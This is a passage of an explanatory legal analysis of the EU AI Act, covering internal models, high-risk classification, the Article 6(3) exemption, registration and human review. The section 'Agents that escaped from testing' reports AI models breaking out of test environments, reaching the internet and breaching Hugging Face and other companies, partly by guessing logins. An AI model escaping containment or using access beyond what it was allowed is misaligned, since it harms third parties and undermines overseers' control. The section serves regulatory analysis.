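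Yew and colleagues repeat the complaint that the Act doesn't define a free and open-source licence. The Commission partly filled this gap in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. Under these guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires separate permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences appear not to qualify, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. A licence is at least public, so anyone can check it, unlike a company's research purpose. The guidelines do less to address openly licensed models that only their developers can afford to run.

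### Models used only inside the company

AI companies often use a model themselves before they release it, and some models never leave the company. Pistillo reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites a METR estimate that the best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Act has no such explicit requirement, so whether it covers internal use depends on how several of its provisions fit together.

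Pistillo's main argument for covering these models starts with the tools and permissions a model needs to do useful work. Once the company connects the model to them, the combination is an AI system. If the company gives this system to its staff in the EU, it is putting it into service there for its own use. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The duties for general-purpose models would then apply, even though no customer can buy the model.

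Otherwise, Pistillo argues, the Act would oddly cover an internal system built on a narrow model while leaving out the more capable and potentially more dangerous general-purpose models.

The argument faces good objections. A company could keep the model away from its European offices. Recital 97 itself excludes a provider's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A recital also can't override an article, though it can help a court interpret one.

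A company might use one model to write most of the code for its next commercial model. It might call this an internal process, since customers will only use the next model. A regulator might answer that the first model's work is essential to the product. Pistillo leans towards applying the rules to most internal use but accepts that the question is open.

The position is clearer for a model that the company intends to release. Under the Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow to show compliance, signatories should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market, and continue development only if they find the risks acceptable. The Commission takes a similar view of the Act itself. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks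 run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The duty to notify the Commission of a large model can also begin before training ends, which supports the view that at least some obligations start before release.

### Agents that escaped from testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details.

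The Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission's questions to leading developers cover outside evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

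Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not found that either company broke the law. If it does, it can fine that company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

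Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. This reading follows the words of Article 2(8). The Act regulates products, so it normally applies when a company decides to supply or use a system, and an escape involves no such decision.

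An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but not which provision lets it. Article 2(1) contains no general rule that an effect in the EU is enough for the Act to apply. The rule on outputs comes closest, but it covers systems rather than models, and recital 22 refers to output intended for use in the EU. An agent that breaks into a company's servers was not intended to do so. The exception for real-world testing also fits poorly, because the Act defines such testing as a planned exercise to gather data outside a laboratory.

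The Commission has a better argument if it starts with the company's earlier conduct instead of the escape. If the model was on the market or on its way there, the developer may have had to assess, before the test began, the risk of losing control of it. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code of Practice, so the AI Office has written commitments to check.

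The facts about the Hugging Face breach make that harder. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. If OpenAI used that model only for research and never meant to release it, Scannell's reading is stronger. If staff also used it for ordinary work, the Act could cover it under Pistillo's argument. Investigators would therefore need internal records of who used the model, where and for what, as well as the attack logs.

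The Commission has already treated at least one testing incident as reportable. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report required under the Act after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. This shows how the Commission views its own powers, though a court could disagree.

Even if the Act applies, the AI Office's strongest powers may not help much. The Office can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but an internal model has no customers to recall it from. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators specify what they can require to prevent the next incident, possibly including limits on a model's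 internet access until the company has fixed the safety problems.

### Google's "experimental" release

A release label can matter under voluntary promises too. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, as an "experimental" version. It did not publish a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new public models, and had signed further safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

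Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because Google considered the release experimental. Doshi said the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a first card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release and before general availability. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them.

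Google had a reasonable case for releasing a model in stages, since early users find problems that a company's own testers miss. But members of the public were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the label did not reduce their exposure to its risks. The missing card mattered most in those first weeks, when outsiders knew the least about the model.

The same label would probably not have delayed Google's duties under the AI Act, which began to apply to new general-purpose models in August 2025. The Act's definition of placing on the market depends on whether a company makes a model available in the course of a commercial activity. It has no exception for models that the company calls experimental or gives away.

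## Classifying a system by its intended purpose

Once a company knows that the AI Act covers its system, it has to work out whether the system is high-risk. Article 6 contains two routes into that category, one through regulated products and the other through a list of uses. A provider can check them in this order before it puts the system on the market:

1. Is the system a product that falls under one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product? If not, go to step 3.
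2. Does that law require a third party to assess the product? If so, the system is high-risk. If not, go to step 3.
3. Does the system's intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III? If not, the system is not high-risk.
4. If it does, the system is high-risk unless the provider can claim the exemption in Article 6(3).

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the most detailed guide to these steps. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission appears not to have done so by early December, so parts of the draft may still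 change.

### Regulated products and their safety components

Annex I lists laws that cover products such as toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices and radio equipment. An AI system can be a regulated product itself, as some diagnostic software is under medical device law, or a component of one. A later software update or a remote service can also count as a component.

A component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property (the function test), or if a breakdown or wrong output would endanger them (the failure test).

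The European Commission illustrates the difference with AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, so it does not meet the function test. But if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire, the AI meets the failure test and is a safety component. AI that only schedules heating around a family's habits meets neither test, because the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill. A music recommender in a connected toy also meets neither.

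Providers have much more control over the intended-purpose test than over the failure test. They write the intended purpose themselves, and the main evidence for it is their own instructions and brochures. The evidence for the failure test is the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can go wrong. A lift manufacturer can describe its door-closing AI as a tool for efficient passenger flow, but the door can still injure somebody if the AI fails.

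The European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition in the Digital Omnibus because they feared that the old wording covered too many systems. The amended Article 3(14) keeps both tests but expressly ties the function test to the component's intended purpose. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

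The law firm Cooley describes the aim as preventing overclassification. The change is smaller than it sounds because Article 6(1b) returns any system whose failure would endanger health and safety to the high-risk category. The combustion software is therefore still high-risk and the heating scheduler is not, as in the Commission's draft, which predates the Omnibus. The change mainly rules out arguments that AI is a safety component merely because it sits inside a regulated product.

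The rules are less clear about damage to property. Article 3(14) still mentions it, but Article 6(1b) refers only to health and safety. A manufacturer could argue that an optimisation system is exempt if its failure could ruin a building but not hurt anyone.

The Omnibus also narrowed the condition about third-party assessment. Under Article 6(1c), the condition isn't met if a product needs a third-party assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. This should help makers of connected household devices, which often fall under radio equipment law.

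Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply. In the Commission's view, doing so doesn't change the AI system's category. For example, if the law on toys would otherwise require an outside assessment, an AI safety component in a toy remains high-risk even when the manufacturer does the assessment itself. Without this reading, a manufacturer could leave the high-risk category by choosing a different assessment procedure. Under the Omnibus, high-risk classification doesn't by itself remove the manufacturer's option to self-assess.

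Under a separate arrangement for machinery, a camera system that stops a factory robot when somebody walks into its cell is still a safety component, but the Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The new provisions of Article 6 become applicable on the same date, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

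### Listed uses and the provider's own words

Most software has no connection to a regulated product, so its category depends on Annex III. The annex names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice together with democratic processes. Such software is high-risk only if its purpose matches one of the specific uses listed under an area.

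Small differences in use can determine whether a system is listed. The list includes software that watches for cheating during a supervised exam, but not a plagiarism checker for homework. It also covers systems that score people's creditworthiness, but not those that assess companies from their balance sheets. The European Commission would also leave out a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business, if it uses only business data. A self-employed plumber's business and personal finances are hard to separate, so a vendor stands to gain from describing its inputs as business data.

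Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use. The provider specifies it in the instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Someone classifying a product therefore has to read all of these, not just the page headed "intended purpose".

Suppose a vendor sells software that transcribes meetings. The manual describes it as a way to produce minutes, which is not a listed use, but the vendor promises in its sales brochure that the software will "spot your weakest performers". Evaluating workers' performance is a listed use, so the brochure makes the product high-risk even if the manual never mentions the feature.

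If the vendor promises only meeting minutes and a manager decides to rate staff from the transcripts, that would be "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) treats as a use outside the intended purpose. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of such misuse, but misuse alone doesn't make a system high-risk. A customer who changes a system's purpose in this way may have to take over the provider's duties.

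The provider must classify a system before it goes on the market, so the category doesn't depend on whether anyone has used it. At that point, the only evidence of how people will use the system is what the provider has designed and written.

### Products described as useful for everything

Many products don't have a single purpose. A general assistant can draft e-mails, summarise contracts and rank job applicants, even if its provider never mentions ranking applicants. The European Commission proposes that if the provider's materials present a system as broadly useful, and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies in particular where the system's abilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

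A provider has to describe any limits on a system's intended purpose clearly, concretely and consistently in all its material. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote that use.

Read literally, this would cover many ordinary chatbots. A capable chatbot can grade an essay or compare two CVs, and its maker may well advertise it as help with almost anything. The maker would then need a conformity assessment for a tool that most customers use to write e-mails. That would be odd, because the Commission says the list is meant to exclude most systems even within the eight areas.

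The wording of the Act also supports the critics. Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider specifies, and a provider that never mentions hiring has arguably specified nothing about it. The Act also treats foreseeable misuse separately from intended purpose, and a court might find that the draft blurs the two by using foreseeability to help decide what the intended purpose is.

One argument for the draft's reading is that a company advertising a tool for every office task has specified a use, and office tasks include hiring. A company that doesn't want the duties that come with hiring can exclude it from the tool's stated uses. Under a different reading, the company could earn money from recruiters while claiming that it never intended the tool for them.

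Nannini and colleagues describe a similar choice for companies that build general-purpose AI agent platforms and can't predict how customers will use them. Such a company can restrict the platform's purpose by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest category it can reasonably foresee.

The defence is convincing for a business product whose maker knows that personnel departments buy it. It is weaker for a free chatbot aimed at the public, whose maker may not have mentioned hiring or exam grading simply because nobody thought of them. The final guidelines could require some sign that the provider expects or welcomes a listed use, rather than relying on a broad description and a capable product.

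### One assistant in three versions

Suppose a company sells an office assistant that can read a folder of documents and compare them. The company tries three versions, all running on the same code.

| Version | Advertising | Terms of service | Category under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | "Helps with any office task" | No limits on use | High-risk |
| The same assistant with a hiring clause | The same slogan, plus a video in which a recruiter ranks 200 CVs | No use in hiring | High-risk |
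| CV-ranking tool | "Find your best applicants" | For use in recruitment | High-risk |

All three versions are high-risk, but for different reasons, so the company would have to do different things to change the category.

The general assistant is high-risk because its materials do not exclude high-risk uses. The company can fix this by excluding those uses in its manual, contracts and advertising. Excluding only hiring would not be enough, since an assistant that compares documents can also grade exams or assess loan applications.

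The second version fails because of the video. This could easily be an honest mistake, with the lawyers writing the terms and the marketing team making the video without reading each other's work. An inspector who asked only for the contract would miss the problem. Deleting the video would remove the contradiction about hiring, but the company would still need to exclude the other listed uses.

In an example from the European Commission, software that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications can qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. The exemption doesn't apply if the software chooses the qualifications itself, or if it also evaluates CVs against the description and recommends applicants.

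The company would have to remove the ranking to take its CV-ranking tool out of the high-risk category. Rewording the tool's stated purpose wouldn't be enough, because ranking applicants is the whole product. The tool is high-risk even before the first employer buys it, and it still matches Annex III if a recruiter has the final say over each candidate.

Now suppose the company revises all its materials for the general assistant to exclude every listed use. Under the draft, the assistant is no longer high-risk. If recruiters respect the exclusion, the risk falls too. If they ignore it, the same code still gives applicants the same rankings, so the company has moved to a lighter category without making anyone safer.

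The draft makes this easy because it judges broadly described products by what the provider writes and how it presents them, and doesn't require the provider to block the excluded uses. Article 25 gives providers another reason to do this, since a provider that has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one doesn't have to hand over documentation to a customer who does so anyway. Training the assistant to refuse requests to rank applicants would be more convincing evidence of its purpose than a written exclusion, and would also reduce the risk.

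### AI agents and systems built from several agents

The same problem is more acute for AI agents, because most have the same basic design, a language model that can call on other tools. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent's category depends on its field of use, not its architecture. An agent that summarises meetings is subject only to transparency duties, while one with the same design that screens CVs is high-risk.

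A single agent can also become high-risk when it takes on a new task. By their account, this happens to a finance agent that matches invoices to orders if it also judges people's creditworthiness, and to a customer service agent if it becomes part of credit or insurance decisions. A clinical agent that suggests diagnoses can instead be high-risk under Annex I if its intended purpose makes it a medical device.

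An agent's purpose is harder to fix in advance than that of a program with a few buttons. Suppose someone tells an e-mail agent to pick the five best applicants from an inbox. The agent may work out the steps and carry them out, even though its maker never built a recruitment feature. If the maker sold the agent strictly for sorting and answering mail, and excluded hiring, this use falls outside the intended purpose. If the maker sold it as an agent that can handle anything in an inbox, the draft would probably treat hiring as part of the purpose.

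Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with an inventory of all the external actions the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The inventory would also help an inspector, because a company that ships its agent with a ready-made connection to applicant-tracking software will struggle to argue that hiring was not part of the agent's intended purpose.

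As of April 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. In its May draft guidelines, the Commission briefly addresses systems made of several parts, treating them as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that provide data to a decision-making system.

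A vendor might divide CV ranking among three agents. The first extracts each applicant's work history, the second compares it with the job requirements, and the third uses the comparisons to make a shortlist. On its own, the first agent might seem exempt, since converting documents into structured data can qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. But together the three agents rank applicants, so the combination is high-risk and the first agent can't use the exemption. The law firm Freshfields says companies can't use split architectures to avoid the high-risk category.

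A fourth agent that books interviews with whomever the recruiter has chosen could stay outside. The Commission accepts this for procedural or preparatory parts that are genuinely separable and don't feed into outputs that materially influence the individual decision. The booking agent would no longer qualify if it also gave the earliest slots to the applicants it rated most promising.

The rule works best when a single vendor supplies all the agents. If an employer buys the three CV agents from three companies and connects them itself, each vendor can truthfully describe its product as performing one small step. The passage on combined systems doesn't settle who counts as the provider of the combination. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the division of responsibility along the supply chain, which may clarify this.

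### Education products sold as general assistants

In education, a single product can have some functions that are high-risk and others that are not. Annex III lists AI that evaluates learning outcomes, and the European Commission reads this as covering assessments that count towards a grade or qualification. Software that marks such exams is high-risk, but tutoring software that explains mistakes and adjusts the difficulty of exercises is not. Nor is a language app that students use by choice, unless it leads to an officially recognised certificate.

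A firm might make software that comments on essays and marks them out of 20. If the firm sells it to schools for marking coursework, the software is a high-risk system with all the duties that follow. If the firm calls it a writing assistant for everyone, it can hope to sell the same software to the same schools without those duties, and to office workers too. Teachers will find the marking feature even if the firm doesn't advertise it. Yew and colleagues' education example involves this kind of relabelling.

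Under the draft guidelines, a broad description no longer protects the firm, because grading is a feasible and foreseeable use of software that produces marks. Calling the product a general-purpose model wouldn't help either, because a finished writing application is a system and needs its own classification.

The firm would do better to present the software as a practice tool. That description is accurate if students use the software to improve their drafts and teachers don't use the marks. But the Commission gives the example of a learning assistant that mostly provides feedback and also reports grades at the end of each unit. The assistant is high-risk because teachers use those reports when deciding final grades.

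The mark out of 20 is therefore the feature to examine. If the firm removes it and keeps the comments, it has redesigned the product, and teachers have no number to copy. If the firm keeps the mark but prints "for practice only" throughout its materials, the software may well count as a tutoring tool, even though teachers can still enter the marks in the gradebook.

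## Claiming the exemption from the high-risk category

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider exempt a system with a use listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if the system only does one of four limited kinds of work, such as reformatting documents or checking finished decisions for inconsistencies. This exemption, also called the "filter", doesn't cover AI that is high-risk because of the rules on regulated products. *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing for employers from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that many organisations have looked to the filter to avoid the high-risk category, and warns that it offers limited relief.

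A system must meet at least one of the four conditions to be exempt. A company can't just argue that its product is harmless, because the European Commission's draft guidelines rule out any separate assessment of how risky a system is. A system that meets a condition can be exempt even if some risk remains. But the Commission also wants providers to read the conditions narrowly and to keep in mind that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. So a provider whose system fits the wording of a condition still has to consider how much the system affects the decision.

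### The four conditions

A *narrow procedural task* changes how information is arranged without evaluating it. Software that sorts school applications by the year group applied for can qualify, as can software that converts scanned visa documents into text, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. The visa software would lose the exemption if it hid some documents or labelled them "useful" and "less useful", because the official would then be reading a file the software had already assessed.

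A system can also be exempt if it *improves the result of finished human work*. According to the European Commission, the improvement should not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. If a recruiter has written a report advising the firm to reject an applicant, software may correct the grammar, flag a contradiction or link each conclusion to the interview notes, but it may not rewrite the report to recommend hiring the applicant. A flagged contradiction may still lead the recruiter to change the recommendation, but the Commission accepts such flags as quality assurance, presumably because a person makes the change.

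The condition on *detecting patterns in past decisions* gives software more influence than the other three. The software may compare finished human decisions with earlier ones and flag those that deviate, and a person may then reconsider them. Recital 53 gives the example of checking whether a teacher has graded inconsistently. Such software may not infer the criteria behind earlier grades and use them to propose a new grade. It should also explain each discrepancy so that the reviewer has a basis for reconsidering the grade.

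A *preparatory task* comes before the assessment and has very little effect on it. For example, an AI system can give the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines to an official deciding on a benefit claim. If the system's output also states that the claimant appears to be eligible, the system is evaluating the case and its task is no longer preparatory.

"Preparatory" is probably the easiest of these terms to stretch, since almost anything a computer does before a person signs a decision could be called preparation. Ranking 200 applicants prepares for the recruiter's choice, but it also determines much of the outcome if the recruiter reads only the top ten CVs. The European Commission therefore looks at the task's role in the decision and how close the task comes to the final human judgement.

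### Systems that profile people

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or performance at work. AI processing is always automated, so the provider has to check whether the system uses personal data to evaluate somebody.

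Barring systems that profile people from the exemption fits its logic, because the four conditions describe software that leaves judgements to people, and profiling is itself a judgement about a person. Without the bar, a vendor could call a reliability score "preparatory" because a manager reads it before deciding.

According to the European Commission, sorting people by age, sex or height is profiling only if the purpose is to predict or conclude something about them. A customs system that estimates a shipment's risk from its route, contents and payment method isn't profiling, because it evaluates goods rather than people.

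A system can also lose the exemption by profiling someone other than the person the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for deviations from a company's past hiring patterns and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters. It might otherwise have met the condition on past decisions, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

That example is hard to reconcile with the teacher example in recital 53. Software that learns how one teacher usually grades and then flags unusual marks arguably evaluates that teacher's behaviour, which would make it profiling. The Commission's examples of exempt systems avoid the problem because they either don't evaluate staff performance or use anonymised data. A cautious provider would do the same, but its tool would be less useful because a school couldn't use it to identify which teachers grade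 inconsistently.

### One recruitment tool, feature by feature

The table classifies each of a hiring product's nine features. Eight come from the European Commission's *Employment* page, which gives examples of exempt and high-risk systems. For the ninth, a feature that corrects a recruiter's report, the classification applies the draft's general reasoning.

| Feature | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
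| E-mails applicants that their application has arrived | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership in the official register | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Books interviews | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | Narrow procedural or preparatory task |
| Audits past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt | Detects patterns in past decisions |
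| Corrects the language of a recruiter's finished report | Probably exempt | Improves finished human work |
| Searches job boards and CV databases and produces a shortlist | High-risk | Filters candidates |
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk | Evaluates candidates |
| Runs background checks and gives each applicant a risk score | High-risk | Profiles people |

As with the CV agents in the previous section, an exempt feature loses its exemption if it feeds the ranking.

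A large effect on the outcome doesn't by itself rule out the exemption. The bar membership check can end an applicant's chances, but the software only reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed", which a clerk could look up, and a member of staff follows up any problem. A background check may use some of the same records, but it turns them into a judgement about the applicant.

The boundary is much less clear between the searchable CV database and the shortlisting tool. In the European Commission's example of a high-risk tool, recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and technical skills, and the software finds matching profiles, including in the agency's own CV database. But a recruiter could type "Python, five years" into the exempt database and get a list of 12 names. The Commission may be distinguishing between looking up what a CV contains and judging how well it matches, but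 it doesn't draw that line in its examples. Until it does so in the final guidelines, a vendor can gain by calling its matching tool a search function.

The page also calls the CV database a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. This looks like a slip, and either condition would be enough for the exemption. Correcting it would still help, since providers have to state which condition they rely on.

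### How the exemption arose

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no filter, so every system with a listed use was high-risk. This simple rule treated software that e-mails applicants a receipt the same as software that ranks them. The Commission currently considers both to be recruitment systems, so without a filter, the maker of the e-mail tool would have to meet all the high-risk duties, even though the tool's worst likely mistake is to get an applicant's name wrong.

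In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed exempting systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. The European Parliament's version, from June 2023, would have made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to send its reasons to a national authority, which would have had three months to object. The provider could have started selling in the meantime, but would have risked a fine if it had misclassified the system.

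In September 2023 more than 100 civil-society organisations asked lawmakers to drop the filter and return to the 2021 rule. They objected that a company subject to the law would decide whether the law applied to it. They also expected authorities to lack the resources to monitor all these self-assessments, which would give unscrupulous developers an advantage over responsible ones. The following month, Parliament's own legal service found the conditions negotiators were discussing hard to reconcile with legal certainty and with the law's aim of addressing harm from high-risk systems.

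The organisations were right about the conflict of interest, but the 2021 rule would not have removed it. Providers would still have decided whether their product had a listed use, and the office assistant example in the previous section shows how much discretion that gives them. The filter adds a second decision that providers make about their own products, based on vaguer wording.

The final Act kept a filter with the four conditions but dropped Parliament's requirement to notify the authority. Under Parliament's procedure, officials could have reviewed every claim early. But they would also have had to handle a notice for each e-mail receipt tool, and any claim they didn't examine within three months would have gone through anyway.

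The European Commission can add to or modify the conditions for the exemption by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Parliament or the Council can block such an act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

### What the provider must write down and register

The exemption frees the provider and its customers from the duties for high-risk systems. In return, the provider must both document its assessment and register the system in an EU database before the system goes on the market or into service.

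According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why it falls under Annex III, which condition applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. For the bar membership check, the provider could write that:

- the software compares the numbers applicants give with an official register
- it does so during recruitment, which is a listed use
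- it performs a narrow procedural task, because it only confirms whether the number is valid
- it evaluates nothing else about the applicant, so it doesn't profile anyone.

An honest provider of such a tool could write this document in an afternoon. Writing it for the CV database is harder because the provider has to explain what the search function does with a query.

The provider doesn't have to publish the assessment, but market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on sale, can demand it at any time and overturn the exemption claim. Secure Privacy expects these authorities to start from the Commission's guidelines, and advises companies that depart from the guidelines to keep a file explaining their reasons, as well as a defensible legal argument.

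The database entry is much shorter. Under Annex VIII of the amended Act, it contains:

- the name and contact details of the provider and of anyone acting for it
- the system's trade name and any other reference needed to identify it
- its intended purpose
- the condition or conditions that the provider relies on
- its status, for example whether it is still on the market.

Anyone can read these entries, except those for listed law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control systems, and for listed biometric systems used in those fields. The excepted entries go into a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. They also omit the condition the provider relies on, so even those with access have to ask for the assessment to learn which condition it is.

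Because these duties have not started yet, nobody knows how many companies will claim the exemption or how well they will document it.

### The dispute over registration

The Commission proposed in November 2025 to abolish registration for exempt systems and keep only the documented assessment. It argued in its draft that these systems pose no significant risk, so requiring providers to register them would be a disproportionate burden. This reasoning depends on providers having classified their systems correctly. Registration is most useful when a provider has misclassified its system, because authorities can use the register to see who has claimed the exemption and choose some claims to check.

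The European Parliament and the Council both restored the duty to register, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm A&O Shearman. In the final text, they call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They also accepted part of the Commission's argument about cost and shortened the registration entry.

The only change to the registration form is that providers no longer have to give a short summary of why they consider the system exempt or list the member states where it is available. Cooley describes the result as a simplified registration procedure.

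In comments published in the Council of the European Union's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), a working paper from March, governments disagreed about how far to reduce the requirements for exempt systems. Ireland welcomed the return of registration and accepted a shorter form, but said the register needed to show whether a system was deployed in a given country. Sweden wanted to abolish even the documented assessment, which it called disproportionate to the risk of these systems.

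Ireland had the better argument on the list of countries. A provider usually knows where it sells its product, so the list is easy to supply, and without it an inspector in Dublin can't use the register to find the exempt systems on sale in Ireland. Dropping the summary of reasons saves little work, since the provider must still write those reasons in its assessment. A rejected applicant who looks up a hiring tool will now see that its maker claims it performs a "narrow procedural task", but not the maker's reasons. Authorities lose less, because they can ask for the full assessment.

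The register also leaves out products whose providers claim they aren't on the Annex III list. According to the European Commission, software that only checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording is outside the list, so its maker doesn't have to write an assessment or register anything, while the maker of the e-mail receipt tool has to do both. A company with a borderline product has a reason to argue that the product is off the list rather than exempt, because that claim isn't publicly recorded. The Commission encourages customers to look up exempt systems in the register before buying, but a missing entry may mean either that the product is off the list or that the provider failed to register it.

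## When a human in the process lowers the category

Many rules give software a lighter category if a person stands between its output and the result. The conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption that mention human review work this way, and so do rules on cars, hiring tools and medical software. The person may catch an error before it hurts anybody. If not, anyone harmed has someone to complain to, and a court has someone to hold responsible.

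An official can easily check that a person is there. The risk depends on what that person does, which is harder to see. Suppose a tool gets 50 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and a member of staff reviews its output. In a simple model,

errors left = E × (1 − r × d × a)

where E is the number of errors the tool makes, r is the share of cases the reviewer really examines, d is the share of errors the reviewer recognises on examining them, and a is the share of recognised errors that the reviewer can and does correct. A careful reviewer who examines everything, recognises 80% of errors and corrects them all leaves 10. One who opens only every tenth file, but is otherwise just as good, leaves 46. One who reads every file but has orders to follow the tool leaves all 50. The model ignores the mistakes that reviewers add themselves, so the true numbers could be worse.

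In all three cases, the company can truthfully say that a human reviews every decision. If the rule requires only that, the company gets the lighter category.

### Tesla's ride service in California

Tesla's "Robotaxi" service in San Francisco uses cars that run the company's driver-assistance software, FSD (Supervised), with a driver at the wheel. Waymo sells rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. The two companies compete for the same passengers but fall into different legal categories.

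The boundary comes from a scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its specified conditions. California counts a vehicle as autonomous from Level 3 up.

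Two agencies apply this boundary. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits autonomous vehicles on the road, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies that carry passengers. The CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules* explains that a Level 2 car does not need the DMV's autonomous vehicle permit and is not eligible for one. The CPUC's autonomous vehicle permits depend on the DMV's, so Level 2 services fall outside that programme too.

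Tesla therefore operates under a charter-party permit, the kind that limousine companies hold. *Tesla Gets Ride-Hailing Permit In California, But It's Not What You Think* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that the company received the permit in March 2025, at first to drive its own employees around. Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, confirmed the category a year later, saying of the person at the wheel, "That is a driver that is not a safety driver" (Gizmodo, *California Regulator Says Tesla's 'Robotaxis' Are More Like a Limo*).

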